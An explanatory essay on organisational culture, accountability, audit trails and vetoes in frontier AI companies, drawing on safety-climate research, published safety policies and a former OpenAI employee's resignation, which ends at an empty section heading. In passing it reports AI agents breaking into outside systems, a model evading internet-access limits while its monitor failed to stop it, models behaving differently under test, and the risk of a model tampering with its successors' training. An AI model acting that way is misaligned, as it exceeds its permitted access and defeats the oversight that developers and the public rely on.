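# Can Organisational Culture and Accountability Be Designed into AI Development?

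## What do culture and accountability mean in AI development?

Organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that shape what people in an organisation do when no rule settles the matter. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The first idea comes from the study of organisations and the second from public administration. Both matter in AI development because a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, make decisions that may have effects far beyond their staff and customers. The companies make these decisions partly under law and partly under safety policies they write themselves.

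Some people hold that rules alone are not enough, and that companies also need an ethical culture, named responsibility, good records and somebody with the power to call a halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Culture and accountability are part of institutional control.

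### The three levels of a culture

Edgar Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) sorts the elements of a culture by how visible they are to an outsider. The most visible are artifacts, which include everything a visitor would see or hear, from the office layout to the organisation chart and the published list of values. At an AI company, they include the safety policy on the website and the safety review in the release calendar. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein illustrates this with pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both tombs and temples. Similarly, a safety review may stop releases at one company and be a formality at another, even though it looks the same on both calendars.

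Espoused values, the beliefs that members profess, lie below the artifacts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published safety policies of twelve companies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to "developing AI responsibly and transparently" and Meta's similar commitment to release models responsibly. Meta scored 10% for leadership tone because it named no specific risks and no way of managing them. Even a detailed value may differ from practice. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which espoused teamwork while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

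The deepest level consists of assumptions that members have stopped noticing. An assumption begins as somebody's proposal. If the group acts on it and it keeps working, people forget that it was ever open to doubt. Schein's 1984 article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* adds that they then teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. An AI company that has shipped early many times without visible harm might come to assume that it can always fix problems after release, though nobody would write that in a policy. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list cultures of "no bad news" and permanent rush among the preconditions of disaster that they see across the information technology sector, and such habits can easily become assumptions that nobody notices.

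A value can become an assumption. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is an espoused belief as long as staff can dispute it, but it would become an assumption if disputing it no longer occurred to them.

### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The panel first defined it properly in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".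 The IAEA later widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

The panel divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the response of staff at every level to that framework. It insisted that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It also expected every organisation to respond to its description with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for self-examination.

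INSAG-4 defines safety culture so that an organisation has one only if it puts safety first. For comparing companies, it is more useful to define safety culture neutrally, as the part of an organisation's culture that determines how much weight safety gets against speed, cost and output, because every company then has a safety culture, whether strong or weak.

Safety climate is what staff report, usually in surveys, about how their organisation really treats safety. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe it as shared perceptions, so one engineer's opinion is not a climate. Staff typically answer questions about whether management gives safety a high priority, whether people share safety information openly, whether training is relevant and whether procedures seem to prevent accidents. Their answers describe conditions at one moment and only indicate the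 underlying assumptions. Griffin and Curcuruto complain that researchers often confuse climate with culture, and that many studies of "safety culture" rest on surveys that measure climate.

### Accountability, answerability and blame

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check, unlike the everyday use of "accountable" as a compliment close to "responsible".

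If an executive who approves the release of a model must defend the decision before a board committee, and the committee can question the reasons, judge them inadequate and cut the executive's pay, all the elements of accountability are present. If the executive only sends the committee a memo, most of them are missing, and publishing the memo would not supply them. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but on Bovens's account it does not by itself oblige the executive to answer to anyone in particular.

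For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, not that they occur. Even bad publicity can count, as can a sanction from a third party, such as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament acts on it. Answerability, as used here, is a duty to explain without the possibility of consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this distinction to AI companies. They argue that a record naming the decision-maker creates answerability, but accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to correction, remediation, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction.

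When people assign blame, they start from a bad outcome and look for a culprit, often the person closest to it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) links this to hindsight bias, in which investigators concentrate on what an operator did wrong and neglect what seemed logical at the time. After a driver died in a Tesla running on Autopilot in 2016, the company emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. US investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design had permitted long periods of disengagement.

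Accountability differs from blame because the duty exists before the outcome is known, and the forum may well approve of what it hears. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, so a reasonable decision that ended badly can pass.

### Audit trails and vetoes

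An audit trail is a record, made at the time, that lets someone else reconstruct what a system did or how people reached a decision. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to an aircraft's flight data recorder. The decision record is the part that covers human decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues say it should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards.

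A human veto is the authority of a named person or body to block or stop an action, rather than only advise against it. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics reviews and impact assessments can produce thorough knowledge of a risk while leaving nobody with the authority to act on it. They propose a veto with triggers fixed in advance and a procedure for appeals.

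A veto is also weaker than a requirement of approval. Shneiderman reproduces and criticises a well-known ten-level scale of automation that includes both. At level five the computer acts only if a human approves, while at level six it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Similarly, a company's product launch that is subject only to a veto goes ahead if nobody objects in time. The difference matters most for catastrophic decisions, meaning those that could lead to mass harm or to harm that nobody can undo, because vetoing such a decision after the fact is useless.

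### The life of a frontier model

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Companies arrange the earlier decisions differently and the stages overlap, but the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic give a fair outline of the process.

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data or, in reinforcement learning, from rewards for completing tasks. Research leaders and executives typically decide how much computing power to commit and what to train the model on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. People still have to judge when to test a partly trained model and whether a worrying sign justifies halting an expensive run. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement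 learning run to strengthen safeguards after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Staff at AI companies often use a model for coding and experiments before its public release. Research and security managers usually decide which systems it can access. Anthropic treats this internal use as a distinct source of risk because a model used heavily inside an AI company might have the opportunity to manipulate its successors' training or tamper with evidence about their safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, covers internal deployment only in some cases. Someone therefore has to decide when a trial has become a deployment and how much access to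 give a model that is still being tested.

**Evaluation.** Specialist teams, sometimes with outside testers, measure what the model can do. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have entered a higher tier of risk. But the tests are only proxies, and OpenAI calls the final determination "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Even this stage, which most resembles measurement, therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the people interpreting the results.

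**Release.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. On that description, the advisory group has no veto. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that weigh a model's risks against its benefits. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers. At both companies, senior people make the difficult judgement of how much remaining risk is acceptable.

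The rules can also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version separates what the company expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

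Response teams look for misuse and malfunction in both released and internal systems. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and inquiries from regulators or the press among the ways it may learn of an incident. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. They can misjudge an event without noticing at first. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in May 2026 OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents being tested, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

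### An ambiguous result two days before launch

In an invented case, a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. Its policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 70% or more on a 200-question test of how well it can help with dangerous biology. On Tuesday, the model scores 66% on the standard test. An evaluator then repeats the test, giving the model a search tool and more attempts per question, and it scores 73%. With 200 questions, chance alone could shift either score by six or seven points. A larger test would settle whether the model reaches 70%, but it would take a week.

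The company's rule set a threshold before anyone had a launch to protect, and without it the staff would be arguing about whether 73% is worrying at all. But its drafters did not foresee two runs with different tools, so the rule does not determine which score counts. A better rule would set a default for doubtful cases. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. Such a default would still depend on someone first admitting that the case is doubtful.

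Culture affects that admission and everything that happened before it, including whether the evaluator bothered with a second run and whether the result went straight to the release manager or into a folder. The manager at one company first asks what the model might do with better tools, while the manager at another asks whether the second run was "really" part of the protocol, and everyone in the room understands that the Thursday deadline won't move.

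The audit trail would include both runs, with their settings and times, and the decision record would show who set the 73% aside and why. These records don't delay the launch, but they let a board committee or a regulator question the decision later, and they make it harder for anyone to claim that there was only one score. Knowing that someone may ask such questions could also make the manager more careful on Tuesday, provided that whoever asks can act on the answers.

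A human veto would let a named person, such as a head of safety who does not report to the release manager, delay the launch for the week the larger test needs. That person would not have to prove the model is dangerous or persuade the sales team. But they would have to learn of the second run before Thursday. If the evaluator has kept quiet and nobody has opened the log, they will not know to use the veto and the launch will go ahead.

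## Why might AI rules need an ethical culture behind them?

In the invented launch case, the company's rule did not settle which score counted, so the outcome depended on what a few people did between Tuesday and Thursday. People who want an ethical culture behind the rules expect such cases to be common. Their argument has four premises:

1. The people who write rules cannot foresee every case.
2. The information that decides a case usually sits inside the company.
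3. Companies make many important choices before any outsider could see them.
4. A company whose managers do not care what a rule is for can satisfy it on paper.

They conclude that rules work only if enough people inside the company want what the rules are meant to achieve.

An airline whose plane crashes loses its own crew and aircraft, so even selfish managers have a reason to take care. In the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, points out that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on people other than those responsible. An AI company therefore needs a culture that is ethical as well as careful, because self-interest will not always lead staff to give weight to the interests of strangers.

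### Cases the rules miss

Few people dispute that rule-writers lack foresight, and AI developers lack it too. Google ran a system that predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches. It worked at first, but Shneiderman recounts that Google withdrew it after two years because its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms and in how people used them. A regulator writing rules for the system in its first year would probably have missed those changes too.

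Drafters can prepare for situations they cannot foresee by setting a default for doubtful cases or imposing a general duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care. But a court or regulator usually decides what reasonable care required only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the company's staff have to guess, and their culture affects how they guess. The premise therefore supports the conclusion that every rulebook leaves some decisions to the judgement of insiders, but it does not show that they will judge well.

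To make up for gaps in the rules, a culture would have to include doubt as well as goodwill. According to Shneiderman, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the manual did not mention the system and pilots had no training in switching to manual control. These omissions came from overconfidence and don't show that the designers were callous.

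Manheim also raises a difficulty for those who, like him, argue that AI needs a safety culture. Safety cultures in other industries grow around routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with known hazards. Most AI risks do not fit such routines, so the usual way of building a safety culture works least well in the unforeseen cases where it is supposed to help most. Manheim suggests substitutes, including formal analysis of future risks, audits and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

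### What outsiders can see, and when

OpenAI's own staff write the safety reports that accompany its launches. A regulator who reads one learns what the staff measured and chose to include. Regulators can get more information through inspections, mandatory incident reports and legal protection for employees who disclose problems. But inspectors depend partly on what staff have written down, and employees have to care enough about a problem to risk their jobs by disclosing it.

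The premise also gives the companies a little too much credit. OpenAI had the decisive information about the unauthorised network traffic for two months before anyone there recognised it. Better access for regulators would not have helped much if they had relied on the engineers' interpretation of that information, but more curious engineers might have helped.

Regulators may also learn of a decision too late to prevent harm. They could require notice before a very large training run, which is expensive and easy to identify. They could hardly require it for the hundreds of smaller decisions that precede a release, such as whether to repeat a test or which internal systems a half-trained model may use. This matters little for most products, because the authorities can order a recall, but they cannot recall a model whose weights have been stolen or undo a mass poisoning that it helped someone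 plan. The case for an ethical culture is therefore strongest for early decisions that are small enough to escape notice but could cause irreversible harm.

### Compliance on paper

Manheim cites fraudulent companies that went through audits and car manufacturers that cheated on emissions tests as examples of companies getting around rules. He thinks most safety measures become box-ticking when people do not care about safety, but that people who do care can use the same audits and standards to improve. This box-ticking is called symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the structures a rule requires without changing its practice. For example, an AI company could set up a safety committee that meets only after each launch decision has been made.

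But the emissions case also counts against the premise. Volkswagen could predict the laboratory test and programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during it. The fraud came to light after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road, and heavy penalties followed. Rules depend less on a company's goodwill when outsiders can check compliance in ways it cannot foresee.

Such checks are harder in AI. The researchers could get hold of a car, but outsiders need the company's permission to get access to an unreleased model. Some models may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even an honest company's evaluations could fail to show how a model will act in use.

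The premises show that rules leave gaps which people inside the company will fill somehow, but not that only an ethical culture can fill them well. Liability for harm or bonuses that depend on safety might also make selfish managers careful. But a court or a board can only reward or punish what it can observe, which brings back the problems of information and timing. The threat of damages is also much weaker for harms large enough to bankrupt the company, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

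### Culture as one layer of protection

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, put culture into a wider scheme in 2020. His proposal has three parts, each meant to secure a different quality:

| Quality | Means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Technical practices | Audit trails, benchmark tests, continuous review of data quality and bias |
| Safety | A culture that managers cultivate | Leadership commitment, invitations to report problems, internal review of failures and near misses, public reports of failures |
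| Trust | Independent oversight | Government agencies, standards bodies, certifiers, accounting firms, insurers |

Shneiderman expects outside bodies to build trust by reviewing how companies design, operate and maintain their systems. Since people may trust a system that does not deserve it, his goal is "trustworthy" systems, not just trusted ones. He does not treat culture as a substitute for oversight. His examples of culture are mostly things a visitor could observe, such as boards and published reports. In Schein's terms these are artifacts, and a company could have all of them while its staff still assumed that meeting the launch date always takes priority. The scheme is a design whose parts borrow from practices in fields such as civil aviation, so a company cannot tell from it how much each part would improve safety.

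A chapter on organisational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives culture a similar role. They argue that an AI catastrophe could happen by accident even if companies were not racing and nobody meant harm. In one of their examples, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model trained overnight and learned to produce offensive text before the researchers noticed. The result was harmless, but a similar error with a far more capable model might not be.

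Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend several layers of defence and use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents to explain why. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Safety culture is one layer, alongside red-teaming and anomaly detection. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety.

Culture may matter more than one safety layer among several, because it can weaken all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss one fault in a thousand. Now suppose that the company is always in a hurry, so testers skip runs, reviewers skim reports and nobody follows up alarms. If each check then misses half of the faults, all three miss one in eight. A fourth check would help less than expected, since the same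 hurried people would run it.

### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

In his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026), David Robinson's main complaint is constant hurry. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier-model launches. He had therefore worked both on the company's rules and on showing that it followed them. He still thinks new rules and laws will not be enough, because the trouble lies in the culture (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

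Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing systems, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error and writes that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He adds that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, and points to the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems.

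Simple arithmetic supports Robinson's argument. If each launch carried a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in twelve launches would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A company can accept those odds if a serious failure means bad headlines and a quick repair, but not if one failure might be irreversible. 爱范儿's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) gives the fullest account of this step. Robinson cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that rapid progress created a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, Robinson reasons, companies have to get things nearly right the first time.

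In Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), Robinson describes his colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices", but he says the company sprints from one launch to the next. He wants AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and the slow, careful planning of nuclear power plants. According to 爱范儿, in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of risk control in finance. He also wants a new science of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals, before anyone builds much stronger models.

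OpenAI disputes the charge. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

OpenAI could point to recent decisions in its defence. Constantin notes that it had shelved the launch of a model called Astra that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. These decisions cost money, and they are evidence against any claim that launches always take priority. They do less to answer the complaint about planning, because a company that cancels a launch at the last moment may have tests that work,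 or it may have rushed the earlier stages, and quite possibly both are true.

Robinson is an unusually well-placed witness, but he is only one, and he chose to leave the company he describes. Some online commenters asked how much money departing employees had made before their consciences troubled them. That question concerns his motives and has little bearing on whether OpenAI employs people who have run a reactor. His diagnosis is harder to assess. After the Hugging Face incident, as 爱范儿 recounts, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as designed. A rule requiring companies to test their shutdown mechanisms might have caught this fault. Robinson could reply that a less hurried company would have tested the mechanism without such a rule, and this failure fits both explanations.

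### Executives' character and binding law

Some critics object to the whole direction of this debate. In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), Aronoff argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. On this view, safety should not depend on whether a handful of people happen to be good, because the public did not choose them, cannot easily remove them, and cannot reliably tell whether their concern is sincere.

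Organisational culture, however, differs from a chief executive's character, because many people share it and it may outlast the person at the top. Robinson's case depends on this difference, since he thinks decent people are working in a careless system. But this reply only partly succeeds. Shneiderman puts leadership commitment first in his list of what makes a safety culture, and executives decide whom to hire, what to reward and how much time to allow for testing. If a new chief executive could undo the culture in a year or two, safety would still depend to a worrying extent on that person's character. Supporters of the argument should therefore want someone outside management to be able to overrule managers, as Shneiderman does.

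Talk of culture might also delay binding law. A legislator who hears that a company is reforming itself has a reason to wait, and a voluntary programme can look like progress for years. Lobbyists who want no legislation could use Robinson's claim that legislation is not enough, whatever Robinson intended. But law can still be necessary even if it is insufficient. Manheim wants standards and audits as well as culture, and Shneiderman's scheme includes government regulators.

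It is also unclear whether talk of culture has been the main cause of delay. When AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Donald Trump pushed back, and the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. That resistance had little to do with trust in the companies' ethics. A fair test of people who praise culture is whether they also support a specific binding rule, with a date and a penalty. Those who do not are open to Aronoff's suspicion.

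### Competition

Even a sincere company faces pressure from rivals, as Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its commitment to pause show. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company now recommends its more ambitious measures to the whole industry instead of promising to follow them alone. It fears that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

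One can read this either as a company that presents itself as unusually concerned about safety giving way to commercial pressure, or as an honest correction, since a promise that would make things worse if kept is a bad promise. Either way, Anthropic could rewrite the commitment because it had written it, which it could not have done with a law. The episode therefore supports the case for binding rules more than the case for relying on a company's values.

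Seven months later the leaders of rival companies made similar arguments in public. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

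Amodei justified his call for a slowdown by warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Any of the leading companies could in theory slow its own progress at any time (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), but the leaders did not propose that each company simply stop. Domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and the president's opposition hindered a coordinated effort. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for stock-market listings that might break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. The leaders' proposals therefore relied on companies acting together and, to an extent, on government regulation.

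### A two-firm game

A simple game-theory model shows what culture can and cannot do under such pressure. Two AI firms each choose to be careful or fast. The table gives their payoffs, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A earns one point more by going fast in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

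Suppose Firm A now has a culture that imposes an internal penalty, *c*, for cutting corners. Engineers may object or resign, for example, and managers may feel ashamed. Against a careful rival, going fast is now worth 4 − *c* to A, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a fast rival, it is worth 2 − *c*, compared with 1. If *c* is greater than 1, Firm A does better by being careful, whatever B does. If *c* is only 0.6, going fast is still better by 0.4, so a mild culture makes the staff unhappy without changing the decision.

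When both firms have a *c* above 1, each earns 3. But if B lacks such a culture, B goes fast and earns 4 while A earns 1. Firm A does not regret its choice, because the extra point would not have made up for cutting corners, but its investors might. B now has four times as much to spend on chips and researchers, and if the game repeats, A may shrink, sell itself or hire a less cautious chief executive. Anthropic describes much the same outcome in its argument about who sets the pace.

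The September statements suggest a different kind of conscience, in which people feel guilty about cutting corners only when their rival is careful. In the model, *c* then applies only in that case. If *c* is above 1 for both firms, each prefers to match the other. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Leaders in this position could sincerely want a slowdown and still keep going. They would need a credible way to check on each other more than better values.

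The model can represent law as a fine, *F*, which a firm pays with probability *q* if it cuts corners. The expected fine, *qF*, adds to the internal cost, *c*, so a firm stays careful if *c* + *qF* is greater than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4 to deter a firm with no internal cost, but only 1.6 to deter a firm whose *c* is 0.6. Culture may also raise *q*, because staff who care about safety tend to keep honest records and report what they see.

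The payoffs cover only the two firms. If fast development could cause mass harm, the public's losses might be far larger than any number in the table, and even one careful firm might be worth having. Real companies also have more than two options, and they may gain customers by being careful, which would reduce the advantage of speed. But a regulator cannot count on that, or on the average firm's conscience. A fine of 2 would deter the firm with a *c* of 0.6 from going fast, but its unscrupulous rival would still gain by doing so, so the regulator has to set the fine high enough to deter the firm with the weakest culture.

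## Can a firm measure its culture and change it on purpose?

The two-firm game represented a company's conscience as a number, *c*. Real managers cannot observe *c* directly, and neither can investors or regulators who hear that a company has reformed its culture. The nearest substitute is the safety climate survey, which psychologists have used for decades in factories, in hospitals and on oil platforms.

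### How a climate survey works

Researchers measure culture by asking staff to rate statements about their workplace, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaging the ratings. The statements should describe what the organisation does. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) collected 29 questionnaires of 3 to 69 questions each, and had four specialists judge how closely each one kept to the company's safety policies, procedures and practices. Half of the questionnaires that strayed from these topics asked how dangerous the job was. An oil driller can truthfully say the job is dangerous even if the employer is careful about safety.

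For the same reason, "My team works on risky capabilities" would be a poor statement in an AI company's survey. "My manager has delayed a launch over an unclear test result" would be better, because it describes something the company did, which colleagues can confirm or dispute.

The answers also have to agree before they describe a group, because people who share nothing can still produce an average. Researchers check for agreement with an index called *r*<sub>wg</sub>:

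*r*<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If people chose at random among the numbers 1 to 5, the mean would be 3, the squared distances would be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the variance would be 2. A team whose answers have a variance of 0.5 therefore scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

If eight evaluators rate the statement about delayed launches 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, their mean is 4, their variance is 0.5 and their agreement index is 0.75. If eight people on another team answer 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 1, their mean is also 4, but their variance is 2 and their index is zero. A report that gave only the averages would make the two teams look identical and would omit the answer of 1, which may have come from the only person on the team who has ever brought the manager a bad result.

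Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), who pooled the research on workplace safety, give an index of 0.70 or higher as an example of acceptable agreement. On a five-point scale, that allows a variance of up to 0.6. This threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because employees rarely answer at random across the whole scale. If they avoided the two lowest ratings out of politeness and chose at random among 3, 4 and 5, the variance and the index would both be about 0.67, so they would almost reach the threshold without sharing any view.

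Agreement also does not mean that the climate is good. A team whose members all give their managers the lowest rating has an agreement index of 1, the maximum, and so does a team whose members all answer 4 because they suspect that someone can trace their replies.

### Climate and accidents

A survey is useful for safety only if its scores are related to harm. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, as evidence that safety climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. However, the strength of the prediction varies greatly depending on what researchers measure.

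Christian and his colleagues combined 90 studies of workers, including Swedish fishermen, hairdressers and nuclear plant staff. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. After correction for unreliable measurement, climate correlated at about 0.5 with safe behaviour, such as following procedures and helping to improve safety. Its correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.39 when they compared the shared climate of groups, but only −0.14 when they compared individuals' perceptions. Squaring these two correlations shows that climate statistically accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries for groups and 2% for individuals.

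This difference is a good reason to require agreement among workers. A view shared by a whole crew predicts injuries somewhat better than one worker's opinion of the company, which predicts little about whether that worker will get hurt. Work pressure on groups correlated with accidents at 0.33, though in only a few samples. That is consistent with David Robinson's complaint about constant hurry at OpenAI, although the people in these studies mostly risked ordinary industrial injuries.

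Respondents' moods don't seem to explain the link between climate and accidents. Many of the studies asked the same people about both, and someone in a bad mood might complain about the managers and also remember more mishaps, which would exaggerate the link. But Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation when they used individuals' medical and official records (−0.20) than when people reported their own accidents (−0.13).

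The order of events is a bigger problem. Researchers often measure climate today and compare it with the previous year's accidents. If a colleague lost a finger in March, staff may rate the company worse in June because of the accident.

Beus and colleagues measured the two directions separately. Injuries predicted a group's later safety climate at −0.29, and climate predicted a group's later injuries at −0.24. The gap is small and the margins of error overlap, so influence may well run both ways. How strongly climate predicted later injuries also varied so much between settings that in some there may be no link. What staff thought of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries at −0.30, and it was the only part of climate whose prediction held across settings.

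Culture may predict injuries without causing them, so changing it may not prevent them. Worn-out machinery, for example, may make a plant's staff cynical and also cause frequent accidents, and a new safety campaign would fix neither. Injury counts are also unreliable, since a workforce that is afraid to report injuries can have an excellent record. Beus and his co-authors cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus.

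These results carry over poorly to catastrophic decisions in AI. Serious injuries are so rare that researchers have to count them over long periods, but survey scores predicted later injuries less well as the period grew longer. An AI catastrophe may happen once or never, so nobody can wait for enough cases to check the survey against. An AI company would have to use lesser events, such as security lapses or skipped tests, and assume that they have the same causes as a disaster.

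### Advertised and perceived values

Companies also describe their own cultures. For *The Value of Corporate Culture*, an economics paper published in final form in 2015, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index and found that 85% had a section on corporate culture. Innovation appeared on 80% of the lists of values, and integrity and respect on 70%. The prominence of these values did not correlate significantly with the companies' performance, perhaps, the economists suggest, because such claims are so easy to make. In an earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), they also found that advertised values did not correlate with the values that employees, or even managers, shared.

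They then used employee surveys conducted at more than 1,000 US firms by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Two of the questions concerned senior managers' integrity, such as whether they keep their word. Where employees rated integrity one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the firm's market value relative to its assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher and its profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher.

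Employees who are happy with their pay might rate their firm highly on everything, including integrity. To deal with this halo effect, Guiso and his co-authors controlled for answers to statements that should have little to do with integrity, such as "I can be myself around here". The correlation between integrity and performance remained, but it does not establish that integrity causes success, since managers of a thriving firm may find promises easier to keep. The study also measured commercial performance, so it supports asking employees about values more than it supports any claim about safety.

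Perceived integrity was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in listed firms than in similar private ones, which matters for AI companies that plan to go public. Guiso and colleagues suggest that stock markets undervalue integrity, so managers who watch the share price invest too little in it. They add that a listed firm's chief executive may punish breaches of the firm's norms too mildly, for fear that investors will see a harsh penalty as a sign of wider trouble. However, venture-backed firms showed no such drop after listing, so the decline is not inevitable.

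### A trial in twenty corporations

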